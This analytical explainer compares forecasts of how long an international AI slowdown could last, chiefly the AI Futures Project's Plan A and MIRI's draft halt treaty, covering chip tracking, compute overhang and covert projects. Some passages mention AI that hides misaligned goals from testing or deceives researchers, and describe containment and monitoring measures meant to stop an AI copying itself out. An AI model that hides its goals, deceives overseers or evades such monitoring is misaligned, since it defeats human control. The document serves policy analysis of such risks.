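# How long an international AI slowdown could be sustained: the forecasts and their assumptions

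## What the forecasts are estimating

An international AI slowdown is an agreement between states to develop advanced AI more slowly than their companies otherwise would. Since 2024, a small number of researchers and strategy writers have estimated how long such an agreement could hold, or how much delay it could produce, with figures ranging from a year or two to a decade or more. Nearly all of these estimates concern the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The estimates differ partly because the writers disagree about technology and politics, and partly because they measure different things, all expressed in years.

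### Why some people want more time

The usual reason is that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system smarter than its makers will do what they want. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argued for giving work on this problem, called alignment research, years. An AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing could miss the fault until it was too late to fix. Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. He thinks these delays would add up to far more than a few months, but this is a judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it.

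His group also wants time for governments to make policy, for power over AI to spread beyond a few companies and countries, and for society to cope with mass job loss, according to Axios' *First look*. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also cite the risks of AI being used to make biological weapons, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Some AI developers now partly agree. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, though he expects progress to still seem fast.

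Amodei names two drawbacks of delay, which are that people go without the benefits of AI or that authoritarian states get it first. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, raises a suspicion about motive. It quotes Anthropic's wish for an option to slow or pause, and remarks that a pause by competitors would suit a firm whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. A more technical objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

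If one developer slows down alone, the main effect is that the next one takes its place. In a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused by itself, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. Such estimates usually start from the lag, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has slowed or stopped. It may be longer than the lag because, as Kokotajlo thinks is true of China and the United States, the follower's progress may rely largely on the leader's, so slowing the leader slows the follower too.

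The companies describe the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would favour a pause only if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI noted the competitive disadvantage of that pause and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

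### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown in the strict sense is an agreed reduction in the pace of development that still allows some progress. A pause is an agreed stop at a given level of capability for a stated time, after which development resumes. A halt is an agreed stop with no fixed end date. Writers often don't distinguish between these terms. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

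Barnett and Scher define their halt as a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that development can continue without catastrophe, which they say could take decades. Some proposals combine the forms. The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with a slowdown, followed by a pause near the level of top human experts. That pause could last as long as alignment remained unsolved, and because nobody would be bound to end it, it is hard to distinguish from a halt.

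### Four different numbers of years

A plan calls for a slowdown of a certain number of years. The duration is how long the resulting agreement stays in force and is broadly obeyed. The delay gained is how much later superintelligence arrives than it would have without the agreement. Researchers also complete some amount of useful safety work in the meantime.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Two countries sign an agreement in January 2030 to slow AI development for ten years. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in January 2032. In January 2036 a new government in one country withdraws, and both start racing again. Because the agreement allowed some progress and both countries kept building data centres, the remaining work takes them six months instead of two years, and superintelligence arrives in July 2036. For much of the agreement, safety researchers lacked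 models strong enough to be worth studying, so they did only about as much work as they would have done in three years at the old pace. The planned slowdown was ten years, the agreement lasted six, superintelligence was delayed by four and a half, and the safety work was equivalent to about three.

The quick finish in this example comes largely from compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a slowdown and speeds up progress once it ends. Kokotajlo thinks that developers who resumed racing after a breakdown might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. His group therefore proposes that, if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it was signed.

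The delay to AI development can also outlast the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their own draft does not go that far, because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI. Safety research can likewise advance more than the number of years suggests. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of research by humans alone would solve alignment, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, could solve it in a few years. In his view, a decade is worth little unless it produces such researchers.

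AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten-year delay should not be confused with an estimate of how long a real agreement would survive.

### Why the plans control chips

Most proposals would limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Compute is often measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban anyone from gathering more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Chips with that much computing power cost about $500,000 in 2025.

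Chips suit the purpose because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, they come from a narrow supply chain, and an inspector can count them. But a better training method is information, and anyone who has it can copy it with almost no effort.

Counting chips is one part of verification, which means checking that other parties are keeping an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favoured tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to find and improving techniques let many separate sites train one model together. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, they could verify a chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around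 the world, provided that nobody can extract the secret key inside it. Scher and Thiergart regard checking what a chip is doing as much harder than checking where it is. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development.

This kind of control weakens with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. If that rate continued, a training run that needs 100,000 H100e today would need about 410 in five years and about two in ten years, assuming it took the same amount of time. A limit on chips that looks strict when the treaty is signed would by then prevent very little, which is why their treaty restricts some research as well as hardware.

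### How a slowdown ends

The good ending for a slowdown is a planned exit, in which the parties lift the limits because the conditions they were waiting for have been met. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solved alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. In every other ending, at least some of the parties don't choose when the slowdown ends.

In a breakdown, the agreement fails openly because a party withdraws, or compliance weakens until the limits mean little, for political or economic reasons. A covert project is a secret AI programme that a party runs in breach of the agreement, which may still appear to be working. The outcome then depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to act after a rival begins a secret advance and before that advance becomes decisive. An outsider, a state that never joined, can overtake the parties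 without breaching the agreement. The limits can also fail when every signatory complies, if the restricted capability comes to need so little compute that they no longer prevent it.

These endings make one another more likely. Cheaper training makes a covert project easier to hide and lets an outsider catch up sooner. Suspicion alone could also end a working agreement, if a government wrongly believes its rival has a secret programme. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

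One way to turn such dangers into a forecast is to estimate the probability that the slowdown fails in each year. If that probability is the same *p* every year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average lifetime is 1/*p* years, counting the year of failure as a whole year.

| Risk of failure per year | Average lifetime | Half have failed after about | Chance of lasting ten years |
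|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 13.5 years | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 35% |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.1 years | 11% |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 3% |

The average lifetime is longer than most agreements would last, because a few long-lived ones raise it. If an agreement has a 10% risk of ending each year, its average lifetime is ten years, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. If the parties also plan to end it after ten years, the average falls to about six and a half years.

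Small risks from separate causes also add up. Suppose the yearly chance that a slowdown ends is 5% from political breakdown, 3% from a covert project and 2% from an outsider, and that the causes are independent. The combined chance is about 9.7% a year, which gives an average lifetime of a little over ten years. A forecaster who considered only political breakdown would have estimated twenty years.

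A constant rate is a simplification. Algorithmic progress should push the annual risk of collapse up over time, while habit and better inspection might bring it down. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by two points a year, it reaches 20% in the tenth year and averages 11% over the decade. The slowdown then has about a 31% chance of surviving all ten years, the same as with a flat 11% risk. But forecasters who agree on the ten-year chance can still disagree about the first three years, which the slowdown has an 88% chance of surviving with the rising risk and a 70% chance with the flat one.

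### Estimates that begin after the signing

Most of these estimates are of how long an agreement would last once governments had signed it, not the chance that they would sign. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. At those odds, a ten-year delay adds between half a year and two years to the average wait for superintelligence.

The condition also changes which governments the forecast is about. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will for cooperation from the start, and Scher and colleagues picture a coalition deeply worried about superintelligence. Governments like that would pay for inspections and accept lost revenue. An agreement between reluctant governments might end much sooner, and an estimate made for worried governments does not apply to it.

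No international agreement to limit frontier AI development was in force at the beginning of December 2026. The United States and China had announced a dialogue in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commits them to exchange views and open a channel for incidents. Their presidents later reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a separate subject, closed on 21 November with a two-year extension and no binding limits. OpenAI's call for shared limits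 on capability and the principles for legislation in a second essay by Amodei were still proposals. thezvi reviewed that essay in early December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

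## The case that a decade is attainable

The most detailed argument that governments could sustain a slowdown for ten years is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and more than a dozen supplements cover topics such as inspections, economics and secret programmes. The group earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in the new one the American government makes only good choices, while other governments behave as the authors would expect them to in reality.

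### The timetable

The story starts in 2027 with AI much like today's. In 2028 AI agents still need human programmers to manage them, but they have disrupted enough jobs to become the main issue in the presidential election. In 2029 advisers warn the new president that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

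According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary by hardlyworking1, both countries declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, though customers can still use existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell models, but only below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

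The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when the best systems match top human experts in almost every profession. The ceiling stays at this level because, according to the scenario, developers could still control such an AI even if its goals were bad. Guards would search everyone leaving the data centres for storage devices, models from rival companies would monitor the AIs, and network connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Without a deal, the scenario allows only two months between top-expert AI and superintelligence, so the pause comes just before the most dangerous step.

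The pause lasts about five years, from 2035 to 2040, although Astral Codex Ten gives about ten. During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them final authority over things like nuclear weapons, while people keep control of everyday policy. Development then resumes, and superintelligence arrives the same year.

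The economy would still change enormously during the slowdown. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a scenario in which the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

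This wealth is part of the case for a decade, because the authors doubt that an agreement would last if it brought people no visible benefits. Growth could be slower than they forecast. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds their economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with slower growth. But slower growth would give governments less reason to stay in the agreement.

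Negotiations may also start too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he expects events to move somewhat faster than in the scenario. If he is right, the process the deal is supposed to prevent might already be under way when negotiations begin in 2029.

### Finding and watching the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.

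New chips would be easier to control than existing ones. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and a few factories in Taiwan, China and the United States make them. Governments could order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and station inspectors in the factories. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace many of the others through sales records. By one estimate, investigators could find 98.5% of all existing chips this way.

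Monitoring equipment in the data centres would show each government what the other's chips were doing. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one to two years to develop. Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic in 2024. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware at a few billion dollars, plus an extra 0.1–1% on the cost of each new data centre.

Inspection gets harder as compute grows. To rule out a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e, inspectors must account for 99% of the world's compute if the total is 10 million H100e, and 99.99% if it is a billion. The scenario allows the United States alone 5 billion in 2032. Inspectors could track most of these chips from the factory, which is easier than searching for old ones, but they would have to make very few mistakes.

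Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the way American and Soviet officials coordinated their plans during the Second World War while still spying on each other. Hundreds of people in each government would be in constant contact, and each country would regulate its own companies. The parties could change the rules as the technology changed, which would be difficult under a fixed treaty, but they would have to keep agreeing for ten years.

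### Open research and more chips

Under what the authors call total research transparency, companies would publish their model designs, training methods and logs from the data centres where they train models. Conversations with customers would stay private. The weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, would also stay private because a secret programme could use them to get most of the way to superintelligence.

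Publication would let outside researchers look for dangerous flaws and let governments check whether companies were obeying the rules. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no firm or government had a monopoly on the best AI. It would make racing less profitable, since competitors could copy a better method as soon as a company found it. Publication would also make safety methods less profitable to develop, so one of the authors suggests subsidising alignment research.

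However, a secret programme could also read the published research. The same author estimates that under full transparency it could use about 38% of all progress in AI capabilities, while the public would have about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. If a small group of auditors saw everything but released only selected information, he expects those figures to fall to 24% and 40%. If the auditors released almost nothing, he expects them to fall to 7% and zero. The authors prefer full transparency, so they accept a considerable leak in return for better safety research.

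This is why they want most progress to come from adding chips, which are much harder to steal than methods. If the parties hold back algorithmic progress and reach expert-level AI mainly by using more compute, a secret programme may have the methods behind the best models and still lack the hardware to train one. Plentiful compute would also make it easier to choose a safer but less efficient design. The scenario therefore lets the production of chips and robots grow fourfold a year.

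Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this left algorithms too free to improve. One argued that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. One author replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if they had enough political support. Another commenter preferred the opposite approach of restricting chips severely and letting algorithms improve. He or she thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

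### Data centres that the rival can destroy

This many new chips would leave a large compute overhang if the deal collapsed. The paper's plan in that case is to destroy the new data centres, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

One method is to give each country a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Another is to build them where the rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its in Canada. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese data centres, and China destroys the equipment to stop them using it. The United States likewise destroys its own equipment in Mongolia. Both countries go back to a smaller, previously agreed stock of compute, in roughly the same ratio to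 each other as before the deal.

The authors chose these locations so that destroying the data centres would not require bombing the rival's territory. According to one author, if the sites were more remote, the two sides might go to war over the data centres, one country might capture and defend them, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

The arrangement should also discourage governments from leaving the deal. If the world's stock of chips grew fourfold a year, chips from before the deal would make up less than 2% of the total after three years. A government that withdrew would lose nearly all its compute and much of the economy that depended on it. But the size of the loss could also weaken the arrangement, because both governments would have strong reasons to look for ways to save their data centres.

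If destruction failed, the deal could do harm. Tom Davidson, one of the critics thezvi cites, calls the extra compute dry tinder. He is especially worried that, without a deal, a chip shortage might have kept AI from improving itself very quickly. In that case the agreement would have created the rapid takeoff it was supposed to prevent. A faster takeoff might still be no more dangerous if researchers had learned enough about alignment before the deal broke down.

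Another critic doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, particularly if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack data centres there. thezvi doesn't consider this one of the harder problems, provided the host country earns enough from hosting them.

The authors acknowledge that the design could fail. Thomas Larsen, one of them, is reported by hardlyworking1 to have concluded that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast scaling has large benefits, inspection is reliable and the destruction would really happen.

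### Why about ten years

The plan's length depends partly on what could end it, and the first threat is politics. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American–Russian START nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan is meant to finish well before a typical agreement would probably fail.

The risk of a secret programme also limits how long a slowdown could last. The paper calculates that China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it secretly developed military AI with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find. That figure depends on how many chips stay hidden and how fast algorithms improve.

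Developers might also eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. This compute would be practically untrackable, because any country could hide a few small supercomputers. Alexander thinks this is a few decades away, so his figure of about ten years comes from the hidden chips rather than from untrackable compute.

The difference matters because governments can slow a secret programme by finding more of its hidden chips. Better inspection would help much less once small machines were enough for such a programme, and the deal would become hard to enforce in every country at about the same time. If that happened after ten years, the parties could not safely extend the pause beyond 2040, even if alignment remained unsolved, whereas thirty years would leave them time to spare.

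A wait of several decades requires algorithmic progress to be much slower than the historical threefold a year. Progress would have to slow to about 1.4-fold a year to spread a thousandfold fall in the compute needed for a training run over twenty years, even before counting improvements in chips.

Waiting also has a downside, because other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, remain in the meantime. Alexander thinks that after some decades of delay these dangers would outweigh the remaining risk from AI.

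These are reasons for the parties to try to finish in about ten years, but they don't show that a slowdown would last that long. One author thinks there is about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within its first decade. The group also thinks that its strictest alternative, a near-total stop called Plan S, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Plan A should last longer only if continued progress and prosperity give people enough reason to support it.

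### The authors' odds

The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures give about a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Asked for his overall view, he said people would not solve these problems in time.

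He has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects American limits to slow Chinese developers as well, so some of the slowdown could start before the two countries agree on inspections.

Another co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future with ten years of Plan A carried out well. He puts the chance at 50% with ten years of a crude, uniform slowdown that strictly limits compute and makes no exceptions for safety research, and at 20% with no slowdown.

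By his personal estimates, slowing down crudely adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a great future, and doing it well adds another 45. His highest figure, 95%, assumes that the deal works. If half of all attempts ended early and went no better than no slowdown, the average chance would be about 58%, not far above his figure for a crude slowdown. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe, unless Kokotajlo's figure includes versions of the plan that governments carry out badly.

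### Five good years against ten poor ones

The same author argues that five well-used years could reduce the danger more than ten poorly used ones. He thinks alignment might take hundreds or even thousands of years of research at human speed. No agreement is likely to last that long, so AI systems would have to do most of the research. A slowdown that allows some progress early on could provide much better AI assistants for this than one that stops progress while AI is still weak and leaves the research to people.

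In an invented example, humans working alone complete ten years' worth of research in ten years. Under a shorter agreement, they spend two years developing reliable AI researchers, which then work for three years at twenty times the human pace. The five years produce 62 years' worth of research. The advantage disappears if the AI researchers deceive people or if experiments can't run much faster than they do now.

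Researchers also need to study AI that is similar to the systems people are worried about. If a long pause had come before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they would have spent it studying systems that developers soon abandoned. Some of their findings might still have been useful, but many would not have been. This is a reason to spend most of a slowdown when AI is close to the level that worries people.

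Finally, an agreement can make it easier to accept what safety researchers call a safety tax, the extra resources a safer design requires. Many current models reason partly in ordinary text, which developers can read for signs of bad intentions. Future models might reason more efficiently in numbers that people can't read. A company in a race would be under pressure to switch, but countries with a reliable agreement could ban the less transparent method and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

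A badly managed slowdown might leave the world worse off. It could use up political support and the leading developers' advantage, and the extra chips could make the next race faster. The author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

But his argument depends on governments being able to tell safe progress from dangerous progress, and much of the science needed for that doesn't exist yet. A crude limit on compute may waste time, but it would be easier for inspectors to enforce. Allowing progress towards expert-level AI also brings the parties closer to superintelligence, which makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous.

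### Greenblatt's ladder

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, linked the time available to political will. His Plans A to D describe how developers and governments might handle the risk of misaligned AI, depending on how much they are willing to do. The AI Futures Project later used the same letters for a similar set of choices.

| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
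|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement provides about ten years | A US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| B | US government backing provides one to three years | The United States slows down somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead |
| C | The leading company uses its lead, which provides months | The United States adds modest rules that cost at most a few months |
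| D | The leading company gives up little of its lead | Companies race as fast as they can |

The plans allow slowdowns of different lengths mainly because of competition. A company acting alone can slow down only until its rivals catch up. A government can protect or lengthen its companies' lead, for instance by restricting chip exports or improving security against theft, but it still has to stay ahead of other countries. Only an agreement with those countries removes most of the need to race, which is why Plan A allows about ten years, compared with one to three under Plan B.

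Greenblatt's ten years is a round figure for how long a slowdown might last with strong political will. It assumes an effective agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that one would last. He considers the AI Futures Project's plan unlikely to happen, as thezvi reports, but thinks it could still do a lot of good if governments carried out only part of it. In his view, inspection and very strong transparency alone would help considerably. This is a reason to work on the plan even if it is unlikely to happen, but it doesn't imply that a partial version would also last ten years.

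### Which assumptions are argued, and which are stipulated

The authors argue that the deal is technically possible because inspectors could find nearly all the chips, monitoring equipment could be ready soon, and a small secret programme would need more than a decade. They also argue that China would have reasons to accept the deal, though its critics disagree. Other researchers can test these claims by building the equipment, checking sales records or changing the numbers in the model.

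The authors mostly stipulate how the United States behaves. In their scenario, the president recognises the danger in time, offers China terms it can accept, including the right to inspect American data centres, and overcomes opposition from the leading AI companies, which the authors expect to be strong. Later American governments also keep making good decisions, helped by trustworthy AI advisers that the country doesn't yet have. A ten-year agreement would outlast at least one president, so the assumption about later governments matters long after the signing.

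The dates are partly a storytelling choice too. Astral Codex Ten explains that the restart comes so soon after the 2040 handover for narrative reasons, and that the AIs could ask for much more time if they needed it. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, objected that readers can't easily tell its goals from its realistic forecasts. Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates them.

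The assumption that researchers solve alignment by about 2040 lies somewhere in between. The plan describes how huge numbers of expert-level AIs might solve it, but nobody knows how much work it will take. thezvi agrees with a critic that the plan needs alignment to be hard enough to justify a slowdown, yet easy enough to solve before the agreement collapses.

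## The case for a halt that could last decades

Plan A works only if researchers can solve alignment in about ten years. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their November 2025 draft agreement to hold even if the work takes several times as long. Governments would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI but let people keep using existing models. The draft has no end date, and governments would lift the limits only once they judged it safe.

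### The limits governments would accept

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join, partly because members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and partly because holdouts could face sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status is delicate, so it could promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

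The central limit would bar anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are free to download, so governments couldn't take them out of use but could stop anyone from improving them much.

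Developers had already passed these limits in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, used about three times the permitted training compute, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make models of the same size more capable. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

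To enforce the training limits, countries would register every cluster of more than 16 H100e and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The table shows the schedule for finding these clusters and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the two training thresholds if its chips ran at half their maximum speed.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
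|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter than this schedule, giving countries 120 days to register every cluster. Either way, inspectors would be watching most of the world's AI chips almost immediately, because a few large data centres hold most of them.

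The draft would also have governments ban or closely monitor research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training models across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred probably matter most. They think governments could therefore track a significant share of the top researchers, but are less confident that governments could detect a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers.

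Governments wouldn't have to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues give an illustrative, undated sequence in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information, then set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs. Next they negotiate the limits and test the inspections before the full agreement takes effect. The last two stages are solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resemble the early steps.

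### Why prepare for decades

The main reason for allowing a long halt is uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Experts disagree widely, and Scher and colleagues think it would be difficult to be confident in a solution even if someone proposed one. They therefore want an agreement that could last a long time but that leaders could end sooner if the problem turned out to be easier. With a five-year agreement, governments that needed more time would have to negotiate again, possibly after some had lost interest.

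Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments might need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Leaders might require progress on these problems before lifting the limits. Each extra condition would make the restart safer, but it would also give the parties another reason to disagree about whether it should happen yet.

Scher and colleagues also want the halt to start early. Once developers have trained a model that can do serious harm, governments must control how people use it as well as limit further training. The same applies to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for the shortage of chips. In August 2025, models didn't clearly have this ability. If Kokotajlo's median estimate is right and AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, governments would need to sign the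 draft well before then for it to work as written.

### A halt that must last, and one that can

One reader who discussed the proposal online agreed that the world might need a halt of several decades, but not that it definitely does. The draft is ambiguous on this point, because Scher and colleagues list halting for decades among the parts of the plan they consider necessary but also describe it as a precaution in case alignment needs more work.

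The two claims set different standards for success. An agreement that collapses after fifteen years has failed if the halt must last thirty, but fifteen years may be enough if the halt only has to be capable of lasting thirty.

Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment is equally likely to take 5, 10, 20 or 30 years, and that any agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. A halt with no end date then has about a 49% chance of lasting until alignment is solved. A five-year agreement that can't be renewed has only about a 19% chance, because it is long enough only if alignment takes five years. Even with a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the open-ended halt would do better, at about 28%. But even at the lower 5% risk, it has only a 21% chance of lasting the full 30 years.

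The same reader pointed out that if alignment might take less time, the speed of researchers' work during the halt matters, and feared that a ban on AI research would slow them down. Another reader replied that safety researchers could ask the governing body for more compute when an experiment needed it. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the training limit, but the United States or China could veto any of them.

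### Why a halt might outlast a managed slowdown

Plan A's long pause comes when AI is already close to superintelligence. Under an earlier halt, a country that cheated would have much further to go, so the others would have more time to respond. This advantage shrinks with every year of development before governments sign.

The research restrictions would also help keep the training limits effective for longer and leave a covert project with fewer outside ideas to use. Unlike Plan A, which has open research, the MIRI draft would forbid publishing, teaching or funding prohibited work.

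A halt could also avoid the huge build-up of chips that Plan A allows, but the draft doesn't guarantee this. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips. The Executive Council could limit yearly production to roughly what was needed to replace old ones, with some room for growth, but it wouldn't have to. Without such a limit, the world could still build up a compute overhang, although demand for chips might be weaker if nobody could train larger models.

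### Why it might break sooner

The losses from a halt grow with time. Under Plan A, people would get better AI and a rapidly growing economy while they waited. Under the MIRI agreement, they could use existing AI and develop specialised tools, but they would give up whatever more capable general systems could have done for medicine, science or incomes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, along with costs to industry and the end of the American lead in AI. After ten years, voters could see these losses more easily than the disaster the halt might have prevented.

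Without an end date, governments would find it harder to ask for patience. A government can tell its citizens that a sacrifice will last five years, but under this agreement it could promise only that the limits would end when the world was ready. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, which would give governments a chance to defend the limits and opponents a chance to attack them.

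The voting rules could also cause trouble. The United States and China would each have a veto over changes, so a new government in either country could block tighter limits, though it couldn't loosen them by itself. If researchers found a much more efficient training method despite the restrictions, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the training limit in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the Executive Council extended the change.

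The existing chips would also allow a fast restart. At the speeds in the table, a data centre with 100,000 H100e could complete a run a thousand times larger than the legal limit in about four months. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but a government determined to race might expel the inspectors instead. The other parties would then have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, all of which the draft permits.

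Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder, such as mutual switches like those in Plan A, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. They left these out to keep such deterrents to a minimum.

### What the authors think could defeat it

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last as long as necessary, but concede this may not be practical. The two main threats they name are countries that never join and secret state projects inside countries that do. The agreement's inspections and penalties are meant to stop both, but the authors say it is hard to predict how well these measures would work.

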